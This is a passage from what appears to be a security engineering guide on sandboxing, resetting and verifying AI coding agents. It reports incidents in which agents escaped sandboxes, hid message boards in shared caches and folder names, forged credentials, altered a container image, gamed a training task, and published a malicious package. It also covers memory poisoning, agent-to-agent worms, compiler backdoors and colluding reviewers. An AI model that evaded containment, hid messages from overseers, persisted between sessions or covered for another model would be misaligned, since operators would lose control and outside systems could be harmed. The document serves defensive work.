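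Under that exception, other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. Agents had already misused a web cache in May. A cache that serves only stored pages is much safer than one that will contact a new address, because an agent can send a message out in the address it requests. OpenAI's report does not give enough detail to tell whether the new service could fail in the same way. The report is also the company's account of its own mistakes, though it volunteered several embarrassing ones.

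Closing off internal storage does not help if agents can write anywhere outside. In a September article for the technology site Techdirt, Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. They imitated an administrator's name by replacing one letter with a near-identical Cyrillic one.

### Environments that were online by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their environment, but in other cases agents had internet access from the start. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found the three incidents described under Contextual Awareness, which involved six runs. According to Willison, Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about whether the environment had internet access. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the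 exercise.

In one of these incidents, Claude published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Automated scanners removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware.

Willison (2026) reported on 6 August that one of Meta's models had also hacked another company during testing, so the test environment must also have had some route to the outside.

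Siddik concludes that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary and recommends testing its network connections in advance. Such a test would quickly catch a mistake like Anthropic's. Before each session, the sandbox can try to contact a known outside address and refuse to start if it gets an answer. If each check takes two seconds, the example company's checks would take 11 hours a day in total across all sessions. The check would find an open connection but not an indirect route like OpenAI's, which someone would have to look for.

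### Is sandboxing enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed this question in a 30 September post, which Green describes as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. Green strongly criticizes OpenAI's security team, which rebuilt its package server in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Green also writes that the incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", since outside investigators were still finding traces of agents on public websites.

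Agents in separate sandboxes still changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. In a passage Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening between different people's personal agents through email, Slack or shared documents. A message that hijacked one agent and used it to reach the next would be a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Green says OpenAI's researchers have shown that such self-copying messages can work, though nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

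This is a stronger challenge than a flaw in a particular sandbox. Even if every barrier worked, the message would still pass through a channel that people opened on purpose. The example company has such a channel in each of its 50 repositories, where an average of 12.5 sessions are at work at any moment. Any session can leave a comment in the code that the others will read, and a company cannot separate its agents from the code they are there to write.

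In July, the security expert Thomas Ptacek had drawn a different lesson from the same events. He argued that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped in this way and attacked most networks. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If so, the remedy is ordinary security work done properly. The shared credential and the unpatched kernel support this view. The unknown flaws support it less well, because a company cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. But ordinary security work also includes arranging a network so that one flaw is not enough for an escape.

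Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They observe that the safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get harder to solve as agents learn to reason covertly. If the safety researchers are right, stronger containment would delay further incidents but not remove their cause.

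Some evidence shows how far the model's own behaviour can be improved. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures reduced this by up to 96%. They included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, having another system check its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. After its incident, OpenAI similarly found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and tools used in its public products.

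Those are large improvements for adding only some text describing the agent's limits and a checking step, and the example company should adopt both. They work best on an agent that oversteps because nobody told it where the limits were. The same description would show a model that was trying to escape which barriers it had to get past. Even the full 96% reduction, starting from one case in three, would leave one in 75, which is far too many for 20,000 sessions a day if ordinary work were nearly as tempting as the test.

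Another objection is that a sandbox restricts too little. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of an agent that had permission to call a gym's booking system, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. Bhushan makes the same point by distinguishing authority failures from containment failures. Sabin reported in *Forget the sandbox* (2026) that by October the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes for similar reasons. None of these arguments supports running agents without a sandbox.

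### Putting shared services inside the boundary

Segmentation still helped at OpenAI, where the firewall refused direct connections even from an agent that controlled its virtual machine. OpenAI also reports no effect on customer data or its products, which suggests that the separation between research and customer systems held. However, the agents were after benchmark answers and may not have tried very hard to reach the latter.

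The boundaries also delayed the agents, though by less each time. The agents reached the internet 18 days after their failed attempt on 8 May, but less than two days after the rebuilt server came online on 6 July. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mainly wanted each layer to cause delay, but here the delay helped little because nobody used the time.

Segmentation with a boundary fixed in advance passes two of the six screening questions, access and speed, for the same reasons as Realignment. It passes the knowledge question only while the agent cannot find a flaw in the boundary. Whether it passes the questions on copies and memory depends on what the sandboxes share, since a shared writable store lets one session help the next. It fails the disguise question because the training code that an agent might sabotage is on the agent's side of the boundary.

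The access diagram should therefore have arrows from each shared service to every outside system it can contact and every session that reads from it. The engineer can then ask what would happen if an agent controlled the service completely, as agents did for a week at OpenAI. For the example company, the exercise looks like this:

| Shared service | How it could connect separate sessions | How it could lead outside | Safer arrangement |
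|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Stored files, even folder names | It fetches missing packages | A read-only store, with a separate machine to fetch |
| Build system | Saved results from earlier builds | It runs agents' code with its own connections | No outside access, and a clean machine for each job |
| Log collector | Agents that read logs see what other agents wrote | It may forward records to a supplier | Agents can add records but not read them |
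| Name lookup | Stored answers to earlier questions | It passes unknown names to outside servers | A fixed list of internal names |
| Code repository | Comments, file names and branch names | It may copy code to an outside host | No outside copies, and checks on what agents write |

The last row is the only case where the purpose is to let agents write. In the other rows, the company can usually remove either the shared writing or the outside connection without stopping the work. A service that needs both should have a separate copy for each group of sessions that must not communicate with the others. Separate copies need extra storage and maintenance, and they become less alike over time. Each one also has to be patched, which OpenAI failed to do with its single copy.

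Two independent firewalls also provide an unusually clear sign of failure. If the inner firewall works, no forbidden connection should reach the outer one, so each connection the outer one blocks means either the inner one has failed or some service is carrying traffic around it. Other signs are files in the package store that no build put there, sessions that read what another session wrote, and name lookups that are long, random-looking or unusually frequent. At OpenAI, the earliest sign would have been a non-package file on a package server on 20 April.

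## Resetting what the agent can keep between sessions

When OpenAI rebuilt its package server on 6 July, the rebuild erased the agents' message board, but agents had built another within three days. NIST's Non-Persistence technique makes this kind of reset routine, which removes what an agent leaves behind but does not change the agent.

Ross and colleagues divide the technique into three approaches. Non-persistent information is data that the company generates on demand and deletes after use. Non-persistent services are programs and machines that run for a limited time, since any of them "may have been compromised while executing". Non-persistent connectivity means opening a network link for a particular job and closing it afterwards. Credentials that expire limit permissions in the same way.

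The example company could start each session on a new virtual machine, copied from a clean image (a saved copy of a whole disk), and delete the machine when the session ends. If each machine takes 20 seconds to start, startup would add 111 hours of waiting across the 20,000 daily sessions, or 0.7% of all agent work.

### Why rebuilding works against an intruder

Rebuilding a machine from its image removes any back door an intruder has installed. The intruder then has to break in again and risk discovery, though the flaw they used before may still be there if nobody has fixed it in the image.

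Regular rebuilding does not require the company to know that anyone has broken in. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives this as its main benefit, because break-ins are often hard to confirm. It advises rebuilding often enough to interrupt an attack, but not so often that the system becomes unstable.

The image also has to be clean, so NIST recommends taking it from read-only media or secure offline storage. In an attack at OpenAI, an agent began tampering with the package server's cache on 9 July so that a request for a trusted container image would return one the agent controlled. Any container started or restarted from that image, including during a routine reset, would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the altered image.

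### What a reset leaves unchanged

A misaligned agent doesn't need a back door to persist between sessions, because every session loads the same weights. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency notes that most generative models are stateless by default, meaning they handle each prompt with no memory of earlier ones. Wiping the machine therefore returns the agent to its starting condition, which already includes the misalignment. An agent that plants two hidden flaws a day will keep planting them whether the company rebuilds its machines every 45 minutes or every month.

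A reset can still destroy an agent's progress on anything that takes longer than one session. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much that progress can matter. During the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. About ten hours after the main message board opened, the agent that had started it gave its unfinished research on cheating to a designated successor, a newer agent with the same task. The successor later directed hundreds of other agents.

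OpenAI already gave each run a fresh container, but the dossier was on the package server, so wiping containers could not remove it. Even without a message board, sessions with the same weights might independently choose the same place to hide a note.

Non-Persistence therefore fails the screening question about memory. It also fails on access, because the next session receives new credentials, and on disguise, because the finished work can carry sabotage off the machine. It passes on speed only for plans that take longer than one session. Its results on knowledge and copies depend on whether an agent that expects the wipe can store things elsewhere.

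### Deciding what to keep, filter or delete

The engineer needs a list of everything that one session can leave for another.

| What survives | What it could carry forward | Decision | How to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | A hidden flaw, or a comment meant for later sessions | Keep | Review it and record which session wrote it |
| Memory files | A false fact or a harmful rule | Filter | Limit who can write entries, and check each one |
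| Notes to later sessions | Plans, stolen keys, requests for help | Filter | Pass them only to the session continuing the task |
| Caches | Altered files that later sessions treat as clean | Delete | Rebuild them from a trusted source every night |
| Shared storage | Almost anything | Delete | Erase each session's folder unless a person saves a file |
| Scheduled jobs | Code that runs after the session ends | Delete | Keep a job only if an engineer takes responsibility for it |
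| Accounts and access tokens | A way back in | Delete | Cancel them with the session |
| Training data | Behaviour that a future model learns | Filter | Hold it back until checks are complete |

Caches are easy to forget because they exist only to save time. Ross and colleagues advise engineers to check how long temporary files actually last. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access at OpenAI with a key left in a cache, which also held code for forging access tokens. Because the agents could make new tokens at any time, they did not need to leave anything running on the server. Some earlier agents had obtained tokens that lasted a year, and others had created administrator accounts, 22 of which responders later removed.

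Logs are an exception to the rule of deleting by default, and the company should copy them out while the session is running.

### Memory files

An agent's memory is usually text that it writes in one session and that software adds to the prompt in later ones. Most research on memory security concerns outside attackers. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested documents, web pages and repositories designed to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the planted memories in up to 99.8% of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. When a planted memory was retrieved in a later conversation, the models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations.

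An instruction planted in an agent's memory can stay inactive for a long time. *PerMIT* (2026) describes an attack called Trojan Hippo, which plants an instruction through a single tool call and activates it only in a later session, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) notes that the memory software may summarise a planted instruction or connect it to other entries, so searching for the original wording may not find every trace.

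A misaligned agent could write to memory without tricking anyone, because doing so is part of its job. These experiments suggest that a later session would often act on what it found there, even if the misalignment appeared only in certain circumstances and that session otherwise behaved well. They do not measure how often an agent would abuse its permission to write to memory.

Memory can also cause harm without an attacker. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives an example of a temporary instruction that loses its context and becomes a permanent, unsafe rule. At the example company, an engineer might tell an agent to skip a slow safety test during an outage. If the memory file records only "skip the slow test", later sessions may skip it for months.

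*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves performance on long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. *MemoryDojo* finds that how often such attacks succeed differs greatly between memory systems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as its own security boundary, with separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

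#### GitHub's filter

In *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) describes a way to filter what its coding agent remembers. When the agent stores a fact about a repository, it must cite the lines of code that support the fact. Before using the fact in a later session, the agent checks those lines and corrects the memory if the code contradicts it. Memories can come only from the work of people who can change the repository, and they stay within that repository.

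GitHub tested the filter by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently found and corrected them. This is good evidence that the filter catches outdated facts and crude attacks, but weaker evidence that it would catch a misaligned agent, which could write a harmful memory that cites real code, or write the supporting code itself. The agent also checks the memories, so in a company that runs one model everywhere, the writer and the checker would have the same weights.

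The expiry rule also has a gap. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) says that memories expire after 28 days, but according to GitHub's documentation the timer may restart each time the agent validates and uses an entry, so a memory the agent uses regularly could last indefinitely. The agent can also store facts from changes that people closed without merging, so rejecting an agent's code does not necessarily remove what the agent learned from writing it. GitHub relies on the code check to keep these facts from causing harm.

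The example company should give each entry its own agents keep between sessions a fixed expiry date that using the entry cannot extend. It should also have a person or a different model check new entries.

### One session of the sample agent

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test discovers that the test needs a data file that another test deletes. After 45 minutes, the agent has proposed a change to two files. Its machine also holds three gigabytes of packages and compiled code, a dozen scratch scripts, the test results, some short-lived keys and a memory note that the two tests must run in a particular order.

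Tomorrow the company will need the proposed change, the test results and the session's log. It can destroy the packages, compiled code, scripts and keys, since the next session can get fresh copies of whatever it needs. The note is useful but would be better as a comment beside the tests, where the engineer reviewing the change will see it.

Wiping all memory would make agents repeat work. If each session spent four extra minutes relearning how its repository works, the example company would lose 1,333 hours a day, or about 9% of its agent work. In GitHub's trial with real developers, they merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. If every session at the company proposed one change, that difference would mean 1,400 fewer merged changes a day. Repeating each of those sessions once would take 1,050 hours, or 7% of all agent work. The two estimates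 partly count the same loss, so the company should not add them together.

Wiping the machines takes about a tenth as much time as wiping the memory. The company can therefore wipe every machine and filter most memory, but turn memory off for its most sensitive repositories. If the training code receives an average share of sessions, 400 a day, turning memory off there would add four minutes to each session, or only about 27 hours a day in total.

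Filtering takes some staff time too. If one session in 20 proposed a new memory and a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, the 1,000 daily checks would take a little over eight hours in total, or one minute per engineer. If every session proposed one, each engineer would have 20 minutes of checks a day, and people would probably stop reading the proposals carefully.

### Training as a route of persistence

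If the company trains a model on an agent's sessions, the agent's behaviour can persist even after every file it wrote is deleted. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but had no tool for doing so. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. Deleting that machine would not have undone the reward's effect on the weights.

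The agents that rebuilt the message board in folder names ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later reviewed training records and found that, in rare cases, agents had left notes in shared systems, often for their own later use. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could collaborate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

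OpenAI concludes that this training probably made the message board a more obvious idea. It also suspects that the habit grew out of legitimate training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. The evidence does not prove that the July agents had learned about the board in particular. Agents had invented the first board in May, and METR describes a July agent noticing traces of other agents' downloads on the server, which could have prompted the idea again. Running the same tasks with a copy of the model saved before May would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, rebuilding the server did not remove the agents' tendency to use it for messages.

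OpenAI acted on the models as well as the machines. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using that family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another saved version still running. On 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the one responsible.

The example company should record which sessions contribute to each training run, including through code and transcripts that it reuses as examples for later models. If it discovers an unauthorised channel, it can then identify the affected models and return to weights saved before the channel opened. Discarding the later training could be very expensive. OpenAI's first board operated for 54 days before the server went offline, so going back that far could waste nearly two months of computing. Holding new transcripts back for a week to check them would cost far less, but it would not help with reinforcement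 learning that updates the weights as the sessions run.

### When a new session knows too much

The clearest sign of failure is an agent using information the company did not supply for that session. For example, it might request a server by name when the name does not appear in its task, repository or approved memory. The engineer should first search the log of everything the session read. If the name is not there, the engineer should run the same task several times with the same model on an isolated machine. If the name keeps appearing, the model either learned it in training or can guess it. If it never appears, the original session probably had access to a channel missing from the inventory.

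A random string makes the test clearer because no model could guess it. The engineer can put one in a session's temporary files, wipe the machine and search later sessions for the string. If it appears, some data survived the wipe.

Engineers can detect other failures without studying what the agent knows. A file may be older than the session that supposedly created it, or a program may still be running after its session has ended. Several unrelated sessions may open the same obscure folder before reading anything that mentions it. Agents may also start writing long summaries into code comments shortly before each wipe. If so, the engineer should find out which sessions read those comments.

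## Checking the agent's work before relying on it

An agent fixing a failing test can deliver a deliberately flawed change even if it stays within its permissions, never leaves its sandbox and keeps nothing between sessions. The company therefore also has to check the agent's work.

NIST's technique for this is Substantiated Integrity, which Ross and colleagues divide into three approaches:

- **Integrity checks** detect changes to data, software or services.
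- **Provenance tracking** identifies where a component came from.
- **Behaviour validation** compares what a system does with its requirements or its past behaviour.

Integrity checks and provenance tracking can show with near certainty whether the agent's work has been tampered with and where it came from, but nothing more. Behaviour validation can also detect harm that the author intended from the start, though with much less certainty.

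### Hashes, signatures and build records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A company can therefore detect any alteration to a file by storing its hash somewhere safe and comparing it with one computed later. A machine that made this comparison would have rejected the container image that an agent tried to substitute at OpenAI.

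A digital signature also shows who signed a file. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. At the example company, a separate service could sign each proposed change on behalf of the session that wrote it. If engineers later find a flaw in a change, they can list everything else produced by that session or by the same model version.

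However, training jobs and customers don't run the code the agent wrote. They run what the build system made from it, so the company also needs a record of each build. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public framework for such records. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
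| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | A signed record, made by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

A company with agents should aim for SLSA Level 3, because its build system runs whatever code the agents submit. Level 3 requires a hardened build system, which keeps one build from interfering with another and keeps the signing key away from the code in the build. SLSA dropped its source code requirements in version 1.0 and restored them as a separate track in version 1.2.

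A signed record is only as reliable as the platform that signs it. Reproducible builds reduce dependence on that platform. If the same source and tools always produce exactly the same program, a second machine can repeat the build and compare the results bit by bit. A mismatch means that someone tampered with one of the builds, or that something uncontrolled, such as the time of day, affected the output.

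Getting to that point takes work. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that many organisations cannot regenerate their own programs because they never recorded everything that went into them. Once the example company can regenerate its programs, the check takes only machine time. Rebuilding all 50 repositories every night, at half an hour each, would use 25 machine-hours a night and delay nobody.

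### Verifying the compiler

Two machines will produce the same corrupted program if both use the same corrupted compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to corrupt one without leaving any trace in its source code:

1. Thompson altered the source of a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account.
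2. A further alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the resulting compiler and deleted both alterations from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the trick on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code is enough, and suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. That suggestion is little help to a company whose agents maintain its build tools, because the company does not yet know whether to trust the agents.

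Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, checks a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source *S* with itself. The engineer also needs a second compiler, *T*:

1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *B*₁, contains different instructions from *A* because a different compiler made it, but it should behave in the same way.
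2. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*₁, to get *B*₂.
3. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* really came from *S*, then *A* and *B*₁ do the same job, so they should turn the same source into the same program. If *A* contains something that is not in *S*, the comparison will show a difference. The suspect compiler never runs during the two compilations, so it cannot interfere with them.

Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, a match shows the source and program correspond, and demonstrated the method on GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. *T* can be slow and can even contain malicious code, provided that code does not affect the result. The build must also be reproducible; otherwise, harmless differences will hide important ones.

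Choosing *T* is harder when the suspect is an agent that may have edited many of the company's tools. Wheeler suggests a compiler much older than the one under test, because its makers could hardly have planted a trick aimed at a program that did not yet exist. The example company could use one released before AI agents wrote code, if it can confirm that its copy is authentic.

Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack that would suit an agent with permission to propose changes. The attacker puts malicious code in one version of the compiler's source, waits for the company to build and install that version, and removes the code from the next. Reviewers who read only the latest source won't see the malicious code. The company should therefore run the comparison on every release and review every change between releases.

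A perfect match shows only that the program contains nothing that isn't in its source. The source may still contain a flaw, but people can read source code far more easily than machine instructions.

### What the xz backdoor showed about signatures

In early 2024 a trusted maintainer using the name Jia Tan planted a back door in two releases of xz, a compression tool that most versions of the Linux operating system include. The hidden code could let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines through their remote-login service. Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years, and became a co-maintainer after other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the original maintainer to share control. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long.

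The signatures on those releases were genuine. A signature shows whose key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it doesn't show whether the signer meant well. Provenance records would have helped a little, because one malicious build script was in the published release but not in the public repository, and a rebuild from the repository would have exposed the difference. But Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could have added the script there too. The rest of the malicious code was already there, disguised as test files.

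A misaligned agent would not need two years to earn its access. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, one of the agents had already tried to pressure a maintainer using fake identities.

Integrity checks and provenance tracking therefore fail the screening questions on access and disguise. They pass the question on knowledge, because understanding how a signature works does not help anyone forge one. They also pass the questions on copies, memory and speed, because a machine can automatically refuse every unsigned file, whichever session made it. They are worth having despite the two failures, because without them an agent could avoid the checks on its work by replacing the approved version afterwards.

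### Checks that can catch a dishonest author

#### Human review

A human reviewer can ask why a change does more than the task required. Reviewers do this best when they start from the original request and the code, because reading the agent's explanation first tells them what to expect. Ghanem (2026) adds in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that someone who sees a model's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on that model. The reviewing software should therefore hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own.

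Access to an AI assistant can also make people overconfident. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Reviewers' time is the main limit on checking the agent's work, as "Counting the productivity cost and choosing a set of controls" explains.

The company should also count failed attempts. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of planted flaws, and an agent can rewrite and resubmit a rejected change. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the agent would have about a 40% chance of getting a flaw past the reviewer within ten attempts. Sending a change to a different person after its second rejection would make repeated attempts visible.

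#### Tests the author cannot edit

An agent told to fix a failing test can make it pass by weakening the test, so the build system should run the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot change. If the agent proposes a new test, the system should also run it on the old code, because a test for a bug should fail until the bug is fixed.

It is better still if the author has not seen some of the tests. But ordinary tests often miss rare failures, even though they are good at finding common ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 programs written by AI agents all passed 200 random tests, then failed an average of 387 times each on a further million. A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

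Those were honest mistakes, but a saboteur can make a failure much rarer by choosing what triggers it. Thompson's corrupted login program behaved normally unless someone typed one particular password, which random testing would almost never do. Measuring which lines of code the tests run can help, because a hidden branch shows up as code that no test has reached. This measurement will not reveal a flaw in a line that runs every time, such as a slightly wrong constant in a training program.

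#### Rerunning experiments from raw data

When an agent reports that a safety measure works, a reviewer could check its arithmetic and still miss that it left out the worst results. In a stronger check, someone else repeats the analysis from the raw data with separate code. The system that collects the data stores it, along with a hash, before the agent sees it.

Rerunning the agent's experiments catches invented numbers, missing cases and altered records, but not an experiment that the agent designed badly on purpose. If the agent chose a learning rate that made a promising method fail, a rerun would fail too. The reviewer also has to question the design, perhaps by asking a second team to get the best result it can from the same method.

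Training runs also vary slightly, so two runs may not match exactly even if nobody has tampered with either. The company has to decide in advance how much difference it will accept, and an agent that knows the limit could keep its distortion just below it. If the company reran only the experiments behind its release decisions, and these used 2% of the 80,000 GPU-hours its agents could consume each day, the reruns would take 1,600 GPU-hours a day, or about 67 GPUs running continuously.

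#### Machine-checked proof

For some work, the agent's intentions hardly matter. If someone has written an exact specification in a formal language, the agent can supply a program together with a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A small checking program then verifies that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, so a dishonest agent gains nothing by arguing persuasively.

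The proof covers only the properties written in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but not to contain all the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Ghanem points out that checking work against a specification cannot catch errors in the specification itself, and would leave authority over the specification to people. The example company should therefore have a person write or approve each specification, and keep the specification and the proof checker where agents cannot change them.

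Formal proof suits components whose correct behaviour engineers can state exactly, such as the policy engine that enforces permissions. It cannot establish whether a research result is interesting or whether a safety test measures the right thing, because nobody has a formal specification for either.

### Redundancy and Diversity

Most of the agent's work has no formal specification, so the company will rely on several imperfect reviewers. Two more of NIST's techniques, redundancy and diversity, apply here. Redundancy includes the backups covered in "Stopping the agent and restoring trusted systems" and replication, in which several components do the same job. Diversity makes those components different from one another.

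Ross and colleagues list several kinds of diversity, three of which are useful for checking an agent's work. Design diversity means solving the same problem in different ways. Information diversity means getting the same fact from separate sources, and supply-chain diversity means using different suppliers. Ross and colleagues warn that diversity can be "more apparent than real" when components depend on the same underlying libraries. Language models that share training data can have the same problem.

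#### How many faulty components a group can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how much replication is needed for components to agree on a decision by exchanging messages when some of them are arbitrarily faulty. An arbitrarily faulty component can fail in any way, including by sending different false messages to different components. Tolerating *f* faulty components requires at least 3*f* + 1 components in total, so a group needs at least four to tolerate one.

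Three components are not enough if one of them may send false messages. Suppose *A* tells *B* to approve a change but tells *C* to reject it, and *C* accurately reports to *B* that *A* said "reject". *B* would receive the same messages if *A* had told both to approve and *C* had misreported it. *B* therefore cannot tell which of the two is faulty. A fourth component can supply the deciding report.

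The rule applies when messages carry no unforgeable signatures and there is no outside referee. If reviewers report directly to a trusted program that counts votes, 2*f* + 1 reviewers are enough for an honest majority. If a single objection can stop a change, one honest reviewer is enough, provided that reviewer notices the flaw. But one dishonest or confused reviewer can then block good work, so each objection should go to a person.

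All these rules work only if the number of faulty components is limited, but copies of one model could all be faulty at once. If *n* copies share a misaligned aim, then *f* equals *n*, and *n* can never be as large as 3*n* + 1, however many copies are added. The same could happen if the misalignment appears only in certain circumstances, because every copy reviews the same code and may meet the same trigger. Replication with one model therefore fails the screening question on copies completely, though it still protects against a random mistake in one session or a broken machine.

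#### Do different authors make different mistakes?

Using different authors helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified missile-launch decision. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate with each other. In a million random tests, more than one program failed on the same test much more often than would have happened if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, so students made mistakes in the same places even though they worked separately.

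Wheeler argued that this result does not undermine diverse double-compiling, because two programmers may easily make the same honest mistake but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying back door by accident. With agents, the remaining danger is that one model deliberately edits both compilers, so *T* should be a compiler that the model has never touched.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coding tools, a range of models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority answer from every possible group of three programs still cut average failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures.

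Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request, so asking the same model to "review this as a security expert" is a poor substitute for a different reviewer.

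Using another company's model does not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, the best available reviewer may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

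### Calculating the joint miss rate

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the result for independent reviewers. The second is the covariance, which measures how much their misses tend to coincide. This term follows from the definition of correlation, because a reviewer that misses with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Ghanem uses the same sum of a product and a covariance to describe a model that writes flaws and another that fails to catch them.

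With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.6, the calculation is:

0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0025 + 0.0285 = 0.031, or 3.1%

If the example company's agent plants two flaws a day, or 730 a year, the effect of correlation looks like this:

| Correlation *r* | Both reviewers miss | If one misses, chance the other does too | Flaws that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 5 |
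| 0.3 | 1.7% | 33.5% | 12 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% | 23 |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 37 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of flaws that get through. At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer is still useful, but it catches only 38% of the flaws the first one missed, instead of 95%.

The value of 0.6 is an illustration. The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured is a different quantity, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula requires how often both are wrong, and the company has to measure that for its own reviewers and its own kind of code.

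#### Deliberate cooperation

The formula assumes that each reviewer still catches 95% of flaws. A reviewer that deliberately protects the agent may catch 95% of everyone else's flaws and none of the agent's. If one reviewer protects the agent and the other is honest and independent, 5% of planted flaws get through, the same as with *r* = 1. If both protect it, all 730 get through. The formula can't represent that case, because even with *r* = 1 the reviewers miss only 5%.

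Reviewers could cooperate without exchanging messages, because two copies of a misaligned model might each recognise the kind of flaw it would have planted itself. The studies of voting do not test for this, because the models in them were trying to write correct code. They measure how far honest mistakes overlap, so they may greatly understate the danger from a misaligned model reviewing its own work.

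#### Choosing and testing a second reviewer

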